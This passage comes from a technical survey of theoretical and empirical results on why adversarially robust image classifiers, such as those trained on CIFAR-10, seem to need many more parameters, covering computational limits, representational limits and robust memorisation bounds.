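A modified construction could produce a gentler slope. The task could have thousands of hidden strings, each with its own seed, and inputs that use some strings often and others rarely. A model with limited space would store the common strings first, and its accuracy would rise steadily as it grew. A learner with unlimited computation would store all the seeds instead. So a gradual decline in accuracy as models shrink doesn't rule out a computational limit. But it would also appear if small networks could represent only part of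 a robust classifier, or if a mediocre training method worked better with more parameters, so the shape of the curve doesn't favor the computational explanation.

### Whether natural tasks contain anything similar

The lower bounds depend at every step on strings that have short descriptions but look random to efficient algorithms. Cryptographers design such strings deliberately, but photographs are not produced that way. Garg and colleagues point out that their result, like most theoretical results separating efficient from computationally unlimited learners, leaves open whether real problems behave the same way. They wanted to find out whether computational limits could raise the number of parameters needed beyond any increase that is mathematically necessary for robustness, and one artificial task is enough to show that this is possible.

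More recent work offers some support for a similar effect outside cryptography. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) studies how much structure a learner with limited computation can extract from data. One of its examples is Conway's Game of Life, which was not designed to hide a seed. It is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited computation can predict the grid's distant future by simulating those rules. An observer without enough computation to do this has to learn the recurring shapes that emerge and how they move and collide, which can take a larger model than the rules do.

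The Game of Life example differs from the theorem because the game's short description is too slow to use, so the limited observer needs a larger model even when given the rules. In the task of Garg and colleagues, the seed model runs efficiently and is only hard to find. A small robust image classifier would have to resemble the seed model, because any small network runs efficiently.

Applying the theorem to CIFAR-10 would therefore require showing that a compact rule for robust classification exists, that a small network can compute it, and that efficient training can only replace it with a large collection of separately stored facts. Whether the compact rule exists is a question about what small networks can represent.

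## The representational explanation: small networks may be unable to express a robust classifier

According to the representational explanation, hypothesis (C) in Nakkiran's list, small networks have low robust accuracy because no setting of their weights would do better. On this view, robust classifiers exist, but all of them may be too complicated for the networks in use. Training may fail with any amount of data or computing time because, in Nakkiran's words, "we are not searching within a sufficiently rich class of classifiers".

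A classifier's boundary must pass between the images of different classes. For the classifier to be robust, the boundary must also stay outside a small box around every image that contains all its allowed perturbations. Meeting this extra condition may require the boundary to bend far more often, and each bend requires more parameters.

### A task where every linear classifier is fragile

Nakkiran gave the first proofs that hypothesis (C) can hold. In his simpler construction, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the input is a list of $n$ numbers, each of which independently equals $y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ with probability 0.49. A single number barely predicts the label, but the sum of a long list predicts it reliably. With $n = 40{,}000$, the sum has mean $800y$ and standard deviation 200, so its sign is wrong for only about one input in 30,000.

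An attacker who can change each number by 0.5 can shift this sum by 20,000. Even a change of 0.03 per number can shift it by 1,200, which makes the classifier wrong on about 98% of inputs.

Other linear classifiers have the same weakness. A linear classifier outputs the sign of a weighted sum $\sum_i w_i x_i$. On average, the input moves this sum towards the correct side by at most $0.02\sum_i |w_i|$, while an attacker with limit $\varepsilon$ can move it back by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.02, the attack outweighs the average signal, and the robust error of every linear classifier stays above a constant however long the list is. A classifier that uses only one number withstands an attack of 0.5, but it is right just 51% of the time. Nakkiran also proved that, for classifiers that add up a chosen subset of the numbers, a larger subset improves the best possible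 ordinary accuracy but makes the sum easier to attack.

The task itself doesn't force this trade-off. If a classifier first rounds each number to $+1$ or $-1$, it undoes every perturbation smaller than 1, and its robust accuracy equals the ordinary accuracy of the plain sum. For an attack limit of 0.5, two ReLU neurons can round one number exactly:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1) - 1 = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } x \ge 0.5 \\ -1 & \text{if } x \le -0.5 \end{cases}$$

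A robust network for this task therefore needs only one hidden layer and about six times as many parameters as the linear classifier. The construction shows that a class of classifiers can be too simple to be robust, but this class is far simpler than any network on RobustBench. Nakkiran conceded that readers might find the example unsatisfying because the robust classifier merely cleans its input before classifying it.

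### A task with an easy clue and a hard rule

His other construction makes robust classification exponentially harder than ordinary classification. It starts from a random string $z$ of $n$ bits and a fixed function $g$ that maps each string to 0 or 1. The input and label are

$$x = \big(\varepsilon\, g(z),\; z\big), \qquad y = g(z).$$

The first coordinate reveals the label, so ordinary classification is trivial. But an attacker who can move each coordinate by $\varepsilon$ can hide the label there, and the classifier must then compute $g(z)$ from $z$. Nakkiran chose $g$ to be average-case hard, meaning that no algorithm running in less than exponential time predicts $g(z)$ noticeably better than a coin toss on random strings. A randomly chosen function can have this property. A robust classifier still exists for small $\varepsilon$, because one can round the perturbed bits of $z$ and look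 up $g(z)$ in a table of $2^n$ entries. No network of moderate size can classify robustly, since running it would be a fast way to compute $g$.

A single coordinate that reveals the label looks artificial, so Nakkiran also built a version without one. In this version, the difference between paired coordinates carries the information about the label, and each coordinate alone is uniformly random. A simple classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands random noise of size $\varepsilon$, but it fails under adversarial attack. Image classifiers with ordinary training behave similarly.

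Degwekar and colleagues extended the idea to larger attacks. They encoded $z$ and its label bit with an error-correcting code, so a classifier with unlimited time can repair damage to a constant fraction of the bits and then compute $g$. No efficient classifier does noticeably better than guessing under attack. The proof needs no cryptographic assumption and also works for narrower notions of efficiency, because $g$ only has to be too hard for one class of classifiers and computable by a wider class.

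In these tasks, whoever generates the examples must also compute the hard function, and it is difficult to imagine a natural source of images doing so. Degwekar and colleagues removed this requirement with one-way functions, which let the generator draw a string together with its label without computing the label from the string.

Degwekar and colleagues also described a task with no hidden table. One class is the codewords of a random linear code, and the other is the same codewords with every bit flipped. Parity checks easily distinguish the two classes until an attacker flips about a tenth of the bits at random. The classes are still far enough apart for a classifier with unlimited computing power to tell which codeword was the original. Degwekar and colleagues assume that no efficient program can do this, even if its designer had unlimited time to study the code beforehand. If they are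 right, no efficient robust classifier exists for this task, whereas the task of Garg and colleagues has a short, fast one that is hard to find.

### An exponential lower bound for ReLU networks

Nakkiran, like Degwekar and colleagues, measured difficulty by computing time. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, proved a bound on the number of parameters, for data that look easy to classify. The classes are well separated, with any two differently labeled inputs at least $2\varepsilon$ apart. They are also linearly separable, so a flat boundary classifies every unperturbed input correctly. An efficient algorithm can learn such a boundary from a number of examples proportional to the input dimension $d$.

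For some data sets of this kind, their theorem states, the robust error of a ReLU network stays above a positive constant unless the network has at least on the order of

$$\left(\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-1)/6}$$

parameters. The attack limit can be any fixed fraction of $\varepsilon$, however small.

In the proof, setting $\varepsilon = 0.05$, for example, gives ten grid values per axis, from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. In three dimensions, two coordinates place a point on a $10 \times 10$ grid and the third is its height. Each of the 100 points sits slightly above or below the plane at height 0.5, say at 0.54 or 0.46, and its class depends on which side it is on. The plane therefore divides the classes perfectly, and they are separated by $2\varepsilon$ because neighbouring points are 0.1 apart.

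An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.04 can push every point onto the plane, where its height no longer indicates its label. To be robust at the original points, a network must also label the flattened points correctly from their grid positions alone. It must therefore store which positions had points above the plane and which had points below.

Li and colleagues placed no restriction on this table, so it can assign the 100 points to the two classes in any of $2^{100}$ ways. If networks of a given size could handle all of these assignments perfectly, they could label the 100 flattened points in every possible way. Their VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way, would then be at least 100, or at least $10^{d-1}$ in $d$ dimensions. But the VC dimension of a ReLU network grows at most roughly as the square of its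 number of parameters, so the network has to be exponentially large in $d$.

Two complications weaken the final bound:

- **Errors.** The theorem allows the network to be wrong on some points, so it need not reproduce each table exactly. Suppose it may miss 10% of them. Li and colleagues count how many ways the networks must label subsets containing half the points. At least one such subset receives so many different labellings that the VC dimension must still be at least 5% of the number of grid points.
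- **Architectures.** Different tables might call for different architectures. Every network with up to $M$ parameters fits inside one larger network with at most $M^3$. Squaring this gives a VC dimension of at most about $M^6$, which is why the exponent in the theorem contains a sixth.

With ten grid values, the bound on the number of parameters grows tenfold for every six input dimensions added. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, the bound is about $10^{512}$. The same argument applies beyond ReLU networks to any family of models whose VC dimension grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters.

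The flat boundary fails under attack because it passes too close to the points. *Linear $r$-separability* is stricter than linear separability because it requires some linear classifier to stay correct under every perturbation up to size $r$. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) studies data that satisfy this condition. The grid data are separated and linearly separable, but they are not linearly $r$-separable when $r$ is the attack limit.

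### Networks of practical size

Every network built so far has far fewer than $10^{512}$ parameters. The theorem therefore implies that a network of 10 million parameters can't be robust on some data sets, and it implies the same for a network of 300 million. The theorem alone doesn't explain why the larger network is more robust on CIFAR-10.

A smaller table could separate small networks from large ones. Nakkiran suggested choosing $g$ to be hard only for networks of a particular bounded size. Suppose $g$ assigns a random binary label to each of the roughly 1.07 billion 30-bit strings. A network with 10 million 16-bit parameters can store 160 million bits, and by a counting argument, no network of that size can match more than about 72% of a typical table of this kind. A network with 300 million such parameters can store 4.8 billion bits, which is enough for the whole table. A representational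 limit can therefore create a gap between networks of the sizes that interest us if robust classification depends on the right number of unrelated facts, but nobody has shown that robust classification of photographs does.

Arbitrary labels are also a problem for large networks, because a learner can't infer one grid point's label from the labels of others. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) proves this for nearly the same data, with two values per axis and one tiny coordinate that carries the label. For a training set of 50,000 examples, the construction uses 23 dimensions and about 4.2 million possible patterns. The training set covers at most 1.2% of these, so any learner's average accuracy under attack is below 51%, however large its model.

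A trained network of 300 million parameters would therefore do no better on this task than one of 10 million, even though suitable weights might exist for the larger one. The larger network's shortfall would come from the data part of the three-part split of the error. On CIFAR-10, however, large networks do learn to be more robust from the available images. A representational explanation of this must involve a rule that is too long for a small network but regular enough to learn from a limited number of examples. The rule in the grid construction is long enough, but it is too irregular to learn that way.

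### Images near a low-dimensional surface

Li and colleagues note that images fill only a small part of pixel space. Many researchers model images as points on a curved surface, or manifold, whose intrinsic dimension $k$ is the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying on it. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, Li and colleagues cite earlier work that compressed each image to about ten numbers.

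If the data lie on a suitable manifold, a network whose size is exponential in roughly $k \log d$ can classify them robustly, which is much smaller than a network whose size is exponential in $d$. But this result covers only perturbations that keep the image on the manifold, and an attacker who can alter pixels freely need not keep it there.

Li and colleagues also proved that exponential growth in $k$ is unavoidable in the worst case. Their lower bound on the number of parameters is of the order

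$$\left(2\varepsilon\sqrt{d/k}\right)^{-k/2}.$$

For MNIST, the small value of $k$ lowers the bound far below realistic network sizes. With $k = 10$, $\sqrt{784/k}$ is about 8.9, and the smallest measured distance between differently labelled training images is 0.737. Using that distance for $2\varepsilon$ gives a bound of $6.5^{-5}$, or about 0.0001 parameters, which rules out no network. For CIFAR-10, where the corresponding distance is 0.212, the bound exceeds one parameter only if the images have an intrinsic dimension above about 138.

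The proof also uses only unperturbed points. It places many of them far apart on the manifold, gives them arbitrary labels and shows that a small network cannot fit them all. This limits ordinary accuracy just as much as robust accuracy, so it can't explain why robust accuracy falls more than ordinary accuracy when networks are small.

### Do separated classes point to the algorithms instead?

Li and colleagues conjectured from their theorems that the drop in accuracy under attack comes from the limited expressive power of practical models and is "not due to limitations of existing algorithms". This is nearly the reverse of what Garg and colleagues suggested in the same year. *Does Order Matter* (2026) still cites this line of work to explain why good robust accuracy on new inputs is hard to reach.

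The conjecture was partly a reply to *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, in which Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) blamed the training methods. They measured the distance between differently labelled images in four standard collections, defined as the largest difference in any single pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Data set | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual attack limit |
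|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

In every dataset, the smallest distance between differently labelled images is more than twice the attack limit, so the boxes of allowed perturbations around them never overlap. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

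Yang and colleagues then proved that a robust classifier always exists for separated classes: one that measures the distance from the input to each class and picks the nearest. Suppose the classes in CIFAR-10 really are 0.212 apart and an attacker moves an image by 0.031. The image is then at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other, so the classifier is still right. Yang and colleagues inferred that accuracy and robustness don't conflict in principle, and that current training methods cause the observed conflict.

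But Yang and colleagues' classifier needs the distance to every image that could belong to a class, including those nobody has photographed. Li and colleagues replied that such a classifier may be far too complicated for a network of reasonable size. Their theorem supports this even at the distances Yang and colleagues measured. A separation of 0.212 allows four grid values per axis, and with 3,072 dimensions the lower bound on network size is still about $10^{308}$ parameters.

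The reply shows that separation doesn't guarantee a small robust network, but it doesn't show that CIFAR-10 lacks one, because the bound again depends on arbitrary labels. Yang and colleagues found evidence that real labels are less arbitrary. When they assigned labels to the images at random, differently labelled images were closer together than under the true labels, so real classes have some structure that a classifier can exploit.

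Separation is also limited evidence that a robust classifier exists. Yang and colleagues measured it on finite collections of images, and there may be closer pairs outside them. They also compared only unaltered images. A perturbed photograph of a horse can be far from every unaltered photograph of a deer in pixel distance and still be unrecognisable as a horse, as Bartoldson and colleagues found for some of the images that fooled their best network.

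To show that neural networks can be robust on these images, Yang and colleagues trained standard architectures with access to the test set. On CIFAR-10, one reached 99.99% accuracy under attack. This result shows that suitable weights exist for those images, but the network was large and had been trained on them. Such results are compatible with the work of Li and colleagues, which includes a proof that robustly fitting $N$ given inputs takes only about $Nd$ parameters.

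Yang and colleagues' ordinary experiments are more informative. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood a ten-step PGD attack on about 93% of the training images but only 43.5% of the test images. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the output when the input is perturbed, robust test accuracy was 48.6%. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised it to 52.3%. The architecture was the same, so it could express a more robust classifier than training without dropout had found.

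Later results also show that networks of the same size can differ in robust accuracy. The two WideResNet-28-10 entries on RobustBench are about four points apart. Some of the drop that Li and colleagues attributed to expressive power therefore had other causes. The rest may still be representational, because improved training shows only that a network can reach higher robust accuracy than earlier training had achieved.

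### Fitting the training images takes fewer parameters

*On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023, revised for publication in 2025) compares the sizes of three classifiers for $N$ training inputs of dimension $D$.

| What the classifier achieves | Number of parameters |
|---|---|
| High ordinary accuracy | Polynomial in $D$, by assumption |
| The same, plus near-zero robust training error | About $ND$ more are enough |
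| High robust accuracy on new inputs | Exponential in $D$ in the worst case |

The middle classifier combines an ordinary classifier with a detector for each training image. When an input lies within the allowed perturbations of a training image, that image's detector overrides the ordinary classifier and gives the correct label. The combined classifier therefore resists attacks on training images but not on new ones. The exponential bound in the last row now requires only that some network of polynomial size classify the data accurately without attacks, rather than that the data be linearly separable. This weaker assumption is closer to the situation with photographs, but the bound is still a worst case.

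Li and Li suggest that adversarial training finds something like the middle classifier because that classifier is much smaller than a robust one. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, $ND$ is about 154 million, which is within the size range of actual networks, although the formula omits constants and logarithms. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) derives a requirement of the same order from a different argument about fitting data.

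In their own experiments, Li and Li adversarially trained WideResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 at four widths. Accuracy on attacked training images rose steadily:

| Width factor | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust training accuracy | 64.19% | 79.82% | 97.37% | 99.57% |

The narrowest network failed on more than a third of its training images, which a shortage of data alone can't explain. It may have been too small to fit them, as the representational explanation predicts, or gradient descent may not have found better weights.

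Li and Li also analysed a case in which training clearly causes the failure. Each input consists of several patches. One patch holds the signal, a fixed vector multiplied by the label, and the others hold noise perpendicular to that vector. During training, the attacker can shrink the signal almost to nothing but cannot reverse it. They proved that gradient descent first learns part of the signal, enough to classify unperturbed inputs. After that, the attacked signal is too weak for the network to learn much more from it, and the network fits the noise in each training example instead. It ends with almost no robust training error and a robust test error of about one half or more.

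The network that failed was much larger than it needed to be. A single pair of neurons aligned with the signal would have withstood every perturbation used in training, because their output from the noise patches would be zero and the weakened signal would still have the correct sign.

Something similar probably happened in Li and Li's MNIST experiment, where the attacker could change each pixel by 0.3. They trained a small convolutional network and enlarged versions of it. The network with eight times the original number of filters gave the same answer for every image, so its robust training accuracy was 11.7%. With twelve times the original number, accuracy was 99.3%. The smaller of these two networks very likely could have expressed something better than a constant answer, and training failed to find it. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so rounding them, as in Nakkiran's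 first construction, undoes most of the attack. Two filters can do the rounding, and this network had eight in its first layer.

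## How many parameters it takes to fit training data robustly

Theorists have estimated in two ways how many parameters a network needs to fit a fixed set of training images robustly. Some results limit how smoothly a network of a given size can fit noisy labels. Others estimate how many parameters let a network reach zero robust training error on every data set of a given size. Both kinds of result concern whether suitable weights exist, regardless of whether training would find them.

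### A smooth fit costs more parameters

The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in the input that produces it:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) = \sup_{x \neq x'} \frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

Suppose a classifier takes the sign of $f$, and $f$ equals 1 at some image. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ with respect to Euclidean distance, no perturbation shorter than $1/L$ can bring $f$ down to zero, so the label stays the same. A small Lipschitz constant therefore guarantees some robustness.

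Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) that a small constant requires many parameters. Take a network with $p$ parameters and $N$ training examples, each a list of $d$ numbers with a label between −1 and 1. If the network's squared error on those examples is lower than the noise in the labels by a margin $\varepsilon$, then, up to constants and logarithms,

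$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{Nd}{p}}.$$

If a network has about as many parameters as training examples, the constant is at least of order $\sqrt d$, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10 images. Keeping the constant fixed as $N$ and $d$ grow takes about $Nd$ parameters.

The law rests on three assumptions. Labels must be noisy, meaning that the input does not fully determine them. The weights must be bounded, and a small change in them must change the function only slightly. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function is nearly constant on almost all of them:

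$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f| \ge t\,\big] \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2c\,L^2}\right)$$

Here $c$ is a constant that depends on the distribution. Gaussian noise and points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy this condition. With $d = 3{,}072$ and $c = L = 1$, the function differs from its average by 0.1 or more on at most one input in two million.

The proof starts with a single function, fixed before the data are drawn. To fit below the noise level, the function's outputs must correlate with the random part of the labels. Isoperimetry keeps those outputs within about $L/\sqrt d$ of their average, so they vary too little to match the noise easily. The probability that they match it by chance is at most about $\exp(-Nd\varepsilon^2/cL^2)$.

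Because the weights of a network with $p$ parameters are bounded, a finite list of about $e^{p}$ functions, ignoring logarithms in the exponent, comes close to every function the network can compute. The list is likely to contain a lucky function only if it is long enough to offset the tiny chance that any one function is lucky, which requires $p$ to be at least about $Nd\varepsilon^2/cL^2$. Solving for $L$ gives the law. If the function may instead vary freely between −1 and 1, the chance rises to about $\exp(-N\varepsilon^2)$ and the same argument requires only about $N\varepsilon^2$ parameters, so the factor $d$ comes from requiring smoothness.

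### Applying the law to real images

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier adversarial training results on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images. Robust accuracy in those results jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at roughly 3 million. Because images have low intrinsic dimension, Bubeck and Sellke replaced the pixel count of 784 with an effective dimension of 15 to 150 and calculated that the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, which has about 14 million images, the same reasoning gave at least 10 to 100 billion. Robust ImageNet networks of the time had between 100 million and 1 billion parameters.

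They called this comparison highly speculative. The effective dimension spans a factor of ten, so the MNIST figures agree only loosely.

The theorem gives no useful threshold at these sizes. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proved a version with explicit constants, which he did not try to optimise. For an 11-million-parameter network on CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{Nd/p}$ is about 3.7. Peter's bound divides this by 512 and by the square root of a logarithmic term, so even with $c = 1$ and the largest possible margin, $\varepsilon = 1$, it only guarantees that the Lipschitz constant exceeds some number below 0.004. On inputs of the scale that the theorem assumes, any network that outputs 1 for one typical input and −1 for another already has a constant above 1. The law does describe how the trade-off scales, in that going from 11 million to 267 million parameters,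 for example, lowers the bound by a factor of about five.

The law's dependence on label noise is another difficulty. The margin $\varepsilon$ can't exceed the noise level, so the law would not restrict the network at all if the image fully determined the label, and few CIFAR-10 photographs are ambiguous to a person. The law also does not apply to a network that does not fit the noise, and fitting noise does not help a classifier label new images.

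Isoperimetry may also fail. A single isoperimetric distribution can't contain two large, well-separated classes, because smooth functions are nearly constant on it. Bubeck and Sellke therefore allow mixtures, in which each class can have its own isoperimetric distribution. In their version, the least concentrated part of the mixture sets the constant $c$. Peter replaced this worst value with a weighted average, which gives a stronger bound when the parts differ.

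*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption. For bounded weights and any distribution on a bounded region, the lower bound becomes $\varepsilon\sqrt{N/p}$, without the factor $d$. This bound therefore gives no reason for a network to have many more parameters than training examples. A second bound holds for any number of parameters and is proportional to $N^{1/d}$. For CIFAR-10, $50{,}000^{1/3072}$ is about 1.004, so 50,000 images raise this bound by less than half a percent over a single image. The original law's prediction of large parameter counts therefore depends on photographs being concentrated in the way isoperimetry requires, which nobody has established.

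Peter also covered networks with several outputs, such as ten-class classifiers. The original rate holds if one combines the Lipschitz constants of the separate outputs. For the ordinary Lipschitz constant of all $K$ outputs together, his general bound is weaker by a factor of $\sqrt K$, or about 3.2 for ten classes.

### From smooth functions to classifiers

A classifier's output jumps from one label to another, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The scores that determine the labels do have one, but multiplying all the scores by ten raises it tenfold without changing any predictions. Von Berg and colleagues replaced the Lipschitz constant with class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently.

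They considered a finite class of $e^p$ classifiers, with $p$ at least $N$, and isoperimetric inputs. They also assumed that even the best classifier in the class has some error on new data, because of noise or because the class lacks the right rule. If a classifier's training error is lower than that minimum by a margin $\varepsilon$, then under mild regularity conditions its class stability $S$ satisfies

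$$S(f) \lesssim \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{p}{Nd}},$$

apart from another term of order $1/\sqrt d$. A classifier with $p \approx N$ that fits its training data is therefore, on average, within about $1/\sqrt d$ of a point where its answer changes. An average distance that doesn't shrink as $d$ grows requires $p$ to be about $Nd$, as in the original law.

In this theorem, $p$ is the logarithm of the number of classifiers, so it depends on how precisely the network stores its weights. Eleven million 16-bit weights give $p \approx 122$ million, and the same number of 32-bit weights gives 244 million. For CIFAR-10, $Nd$ is between these values, at about 154 million, so we can't tell from the theorem whether such a network is large enough, even if we ignore the theorem's unknown constants.

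Von Berg and colleagues also trained fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives every output of the previous layer, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The networks had four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 neurons, and all those compared reached at least 99% training accuracy. To estimate stability, they attacked each input with increasingly large perturbations until the prediction changed. Stability increased with width and then levelled off, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 showed the same trend. Stability also increased with width in MNIST networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1, which makes even the scores discontinuous.

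The increase agrees with the theorem, but it doesn't show that the narrow networks had reached their limit. They were trained to fit the labels, not to resist attack, so the same narrow network might have been more stable with other weights. Stability also levelled off early. The largest fully connected CIFAR-10 network has about 36 million parameters, less than a quarter of $Nd$, so the bound allowed more stability than training achieved. Von Berg and colleagues suggest that stability stops rising as a network approaches the best classifier it can express, but ordinary test accuracy was only about 50%, so that classifier would be a poor one.

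Bubeck and Sellke left open whether the law has any implications for robust error on new data. *Does Order Matter* connects the law to that error. Suppose a function has Lipschitz constant $L$ and training loss $\hat R$, and an attacker can move inputs a distance $r$. The robust training loss is then at most $(\sqrt{\hat R} + Lr)^2$, while the robust loss on new data is at least the noise level $\sigma^2$, because noise can't be predicted. With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, $\hat R = 0.04$ and $Lr = 0.1$, the robust training loss is at most 0.09, so the gap between training and new data is at least 0.16. A network that smoothly fits noise must therefore do worse under attack on new data than on its training data.

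The paper uses such gaps to derive a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant that again grows as $N^{1/d}$. A refined version for functions with low robust loss also depends on the attack radius $r$. Neither bound depends on the number of parameters, so these bounds can't explain a difference between small and large networks.

### Fitting every data set of a given size

Results on robust memorisation hold without assuming noise or isoperimetry. A network robustly memorises a data set if its robust training error is zero, meaning that it gives the correct label at every point the attacker can reach from a training input. The theorems give how many parameters make this possible for every set of $N$ inputs in $d$ dimensions, provided that inputs with different labels are far enough apart.

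Li and colleagues proved that about $Nd$ parameters are enough to fit the training data robustly if the attack radius is less than a quarter of the smallest distance between differently labelled inputs. This is plausible because storing $N$ images of $d$ values each takes $Nd$ numbers. They also proved that some data sets require at least about $\sqrt{Nd}$ parameters.

These bounds differ by a factor of $\sqrt{Nd}$. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) narrowed the range in *The Cost of Robustness* by making the bounds depend on the size of the attack. They define the robustness ratio $\rho$ as the attack radius divided by half the smallest distance between differently labelled inputs. At $\rho = 1$, the attack regions around the closest two such inputs touch.

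For Euclidean perturbations, they showed that the lower bound of $\sqrt{Nd}$ holds once $\rho$ reaches $\sqrt{1-1/d}$, which is 0.9998 for CIFAR-10-sized images. For smaller $\rho$, the same kind of argument gives only $\sqrt{N/(1-\rho^2)}$, which is hardly more than the $\sqrt N$ parameters needed to memorise the data without robustness.

Their other lower bound comes from the width of the first layer. Take $d$ inputs that each have one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0, and give them all one label and the all-zero input another. If the first layer has $m$ neurons, an input can move in at least $d-m$ independent directions without changing any neuron's weighted sum. When $m$ is small, a line from the all-zero input in one such direction passes close to at least one of the $d$ inputs. An attacker can then perturb that input and the all-zero input so that the first layer gives the same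 output for both, and the network assigns them the same label. Preventing this requires at least $\rho^2 d$ neurons in the first layer. Each has $d$ incoming weights, so a fully connected network needs at least $\rho^2 d^2$ weights.

Kim and colleagues prove the upper bound by projecting the inputs onto fewer dimensions before memorising them. Projecting onto $m$ dimensions scales the distances between inputs by about $\sqrt{m/d}$ but may leave a perturbation at full length. The regions around differently labelled inputs stay apart if $m$ is about $\rho^2 d$, so the network can be much narrower when the attack is weak.

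The table applies their formulas for Euclidean perturbations to $N = 50{,}000$ and $d = 3{,}072$. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

| Robustness ratio $\rho$ | Nonzero weights: necessary | Nonzero weights: enough | All weights: necessary | All weights: enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00000007 | 220 | 3,300 | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| 0.018 | 220 | 53,000 | 6,400 | 53,000 |
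| 0.3 | 230 | 14 million | 850,000 | 3.8 billion |
| Close to 1 | 12,400 | 154 million | 9.5 million | 470 billion |

Fitting training data robustly takes no extra parameters when the perturbations are extremely small. For larger ones, the number of parameters needed depends heavily on whether the count includes weights fixed at zero. Li and colleagues count only nonzero connections, while Kim and colleagues prefer to count every weight, because computers usually store the zeros too.

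Robustness also depends on whether the parameters are arranged in many narrow layers or a few wide ones. Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, studied networks with fewer neurons per layer than the input has dimensions. To withstand attacks of a fixed radius as the number of training examples $N$ grows, a network's width must grow in proportion to $\log N$, and this is also sufficient if the radius is small enough. With a fixed width $k$, the radius that a network can always withstand shrinks roughly as $N^{-2/k}$. The networks that memorise data with the fewest parameters, without regard to robustness, are only about 12 neurons wide, so they can't be robust on every large data set.

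The constants again make the lower bound weak in practice. With 50,000 inputs, it excludes only networks that are one or two neurons wide. The matching construction has a depth of order $N$, or tens of thousands of layers, compared with 18 in a ResNet-18.

### The bounds for CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, $Nd$ is about 154 million and $\sqrt{Nd}$ is about 12,400. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, which is nearly 900 times $\sqrt{Nd}$ but only a fourteenth of $Nd$, so we can't tell from these two bounds whether it can fit the training set robustly.

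The tighter results don't settle the question either. With the usual attack limit of 0.031 and the separation of 0.212 that Yang and colleagues measured, the robustness ratio is about 0.3. Kim and colleagues proved that their lower bound on the first layer's width also holds for this kind of attack. At this ratio, the layer needs about 270 neurons, or roughly 830,000 weights if it is fully connected. That weight count doesn't apply to a ResNet-18, which is convolutional and uses the same few weights at every position in the image. Its first layer has only 1,728 weights but produces 65,536 values, far more than the 270 required.

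Their improved upper bounds don't cover this ratio. For attacks that limit the change to each value, the bounds apply only to ratios up to $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.018, because many small changes can add up to a large Euclidean distance. The remaining bound, from Li and colleagues, has a logarithm in its main term that raises 154 million to about 1.8 billion, before an unspecified constant. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a robust fit even for the WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million parameters.

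The lower bounds also concern fitting arbitrary labels, so a network too small for some labelling of the 50,000 images may still fit the real one. Training results give a clearer answer. Li and Li's WideResNet-34 with width factor 5 fitted about 97% of the attacked CIFAR-10 training images. It has about 11.6 million parameters, calculated from its layer sizes, which is nearly the same as a ResNet-18, though it is deeper. A stronger attack might lower the 97% somewhat, but about 11 million parameters, far fewer than $Nd$, still seem to be enough for a nearly complete robust fit to these images. Li and Li's narrowest network has only about 460,000 parameters and fitted far fewer of the images, but the bounds can't show whether weights with a better robust fit exist at that size.

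### Finding the weights, and robustness on new images

With about $Nd$ parameters or more, weights that fit the training set robustly need not be hard to find, since a program could write a detector for each training image directly into the network. The computational explanation concerns smaller networks. A proof that suitable weights exist for those networks would not provide an efficient way to find them, and the lower bounds do not address running time. Garg and colleagues' theorem differs because only efficient learners need the extra parameters in their task.

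A model with enough parameters can still be non-robust after training. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues on two simplified models of neural networks. In a random features model, the first layer keeps its random initial weights and training adjusts only the last layer. By their measure of sensitivity, this model remains non-robust however many parameters it has. A neural tangent kernel model, which approximates how a very wide network changes during training, can become robust once it has about $Nd$ parameters. The law of robustness applies to both models, so the parameter count it gives is necessary under its assumptions but not sufficient.

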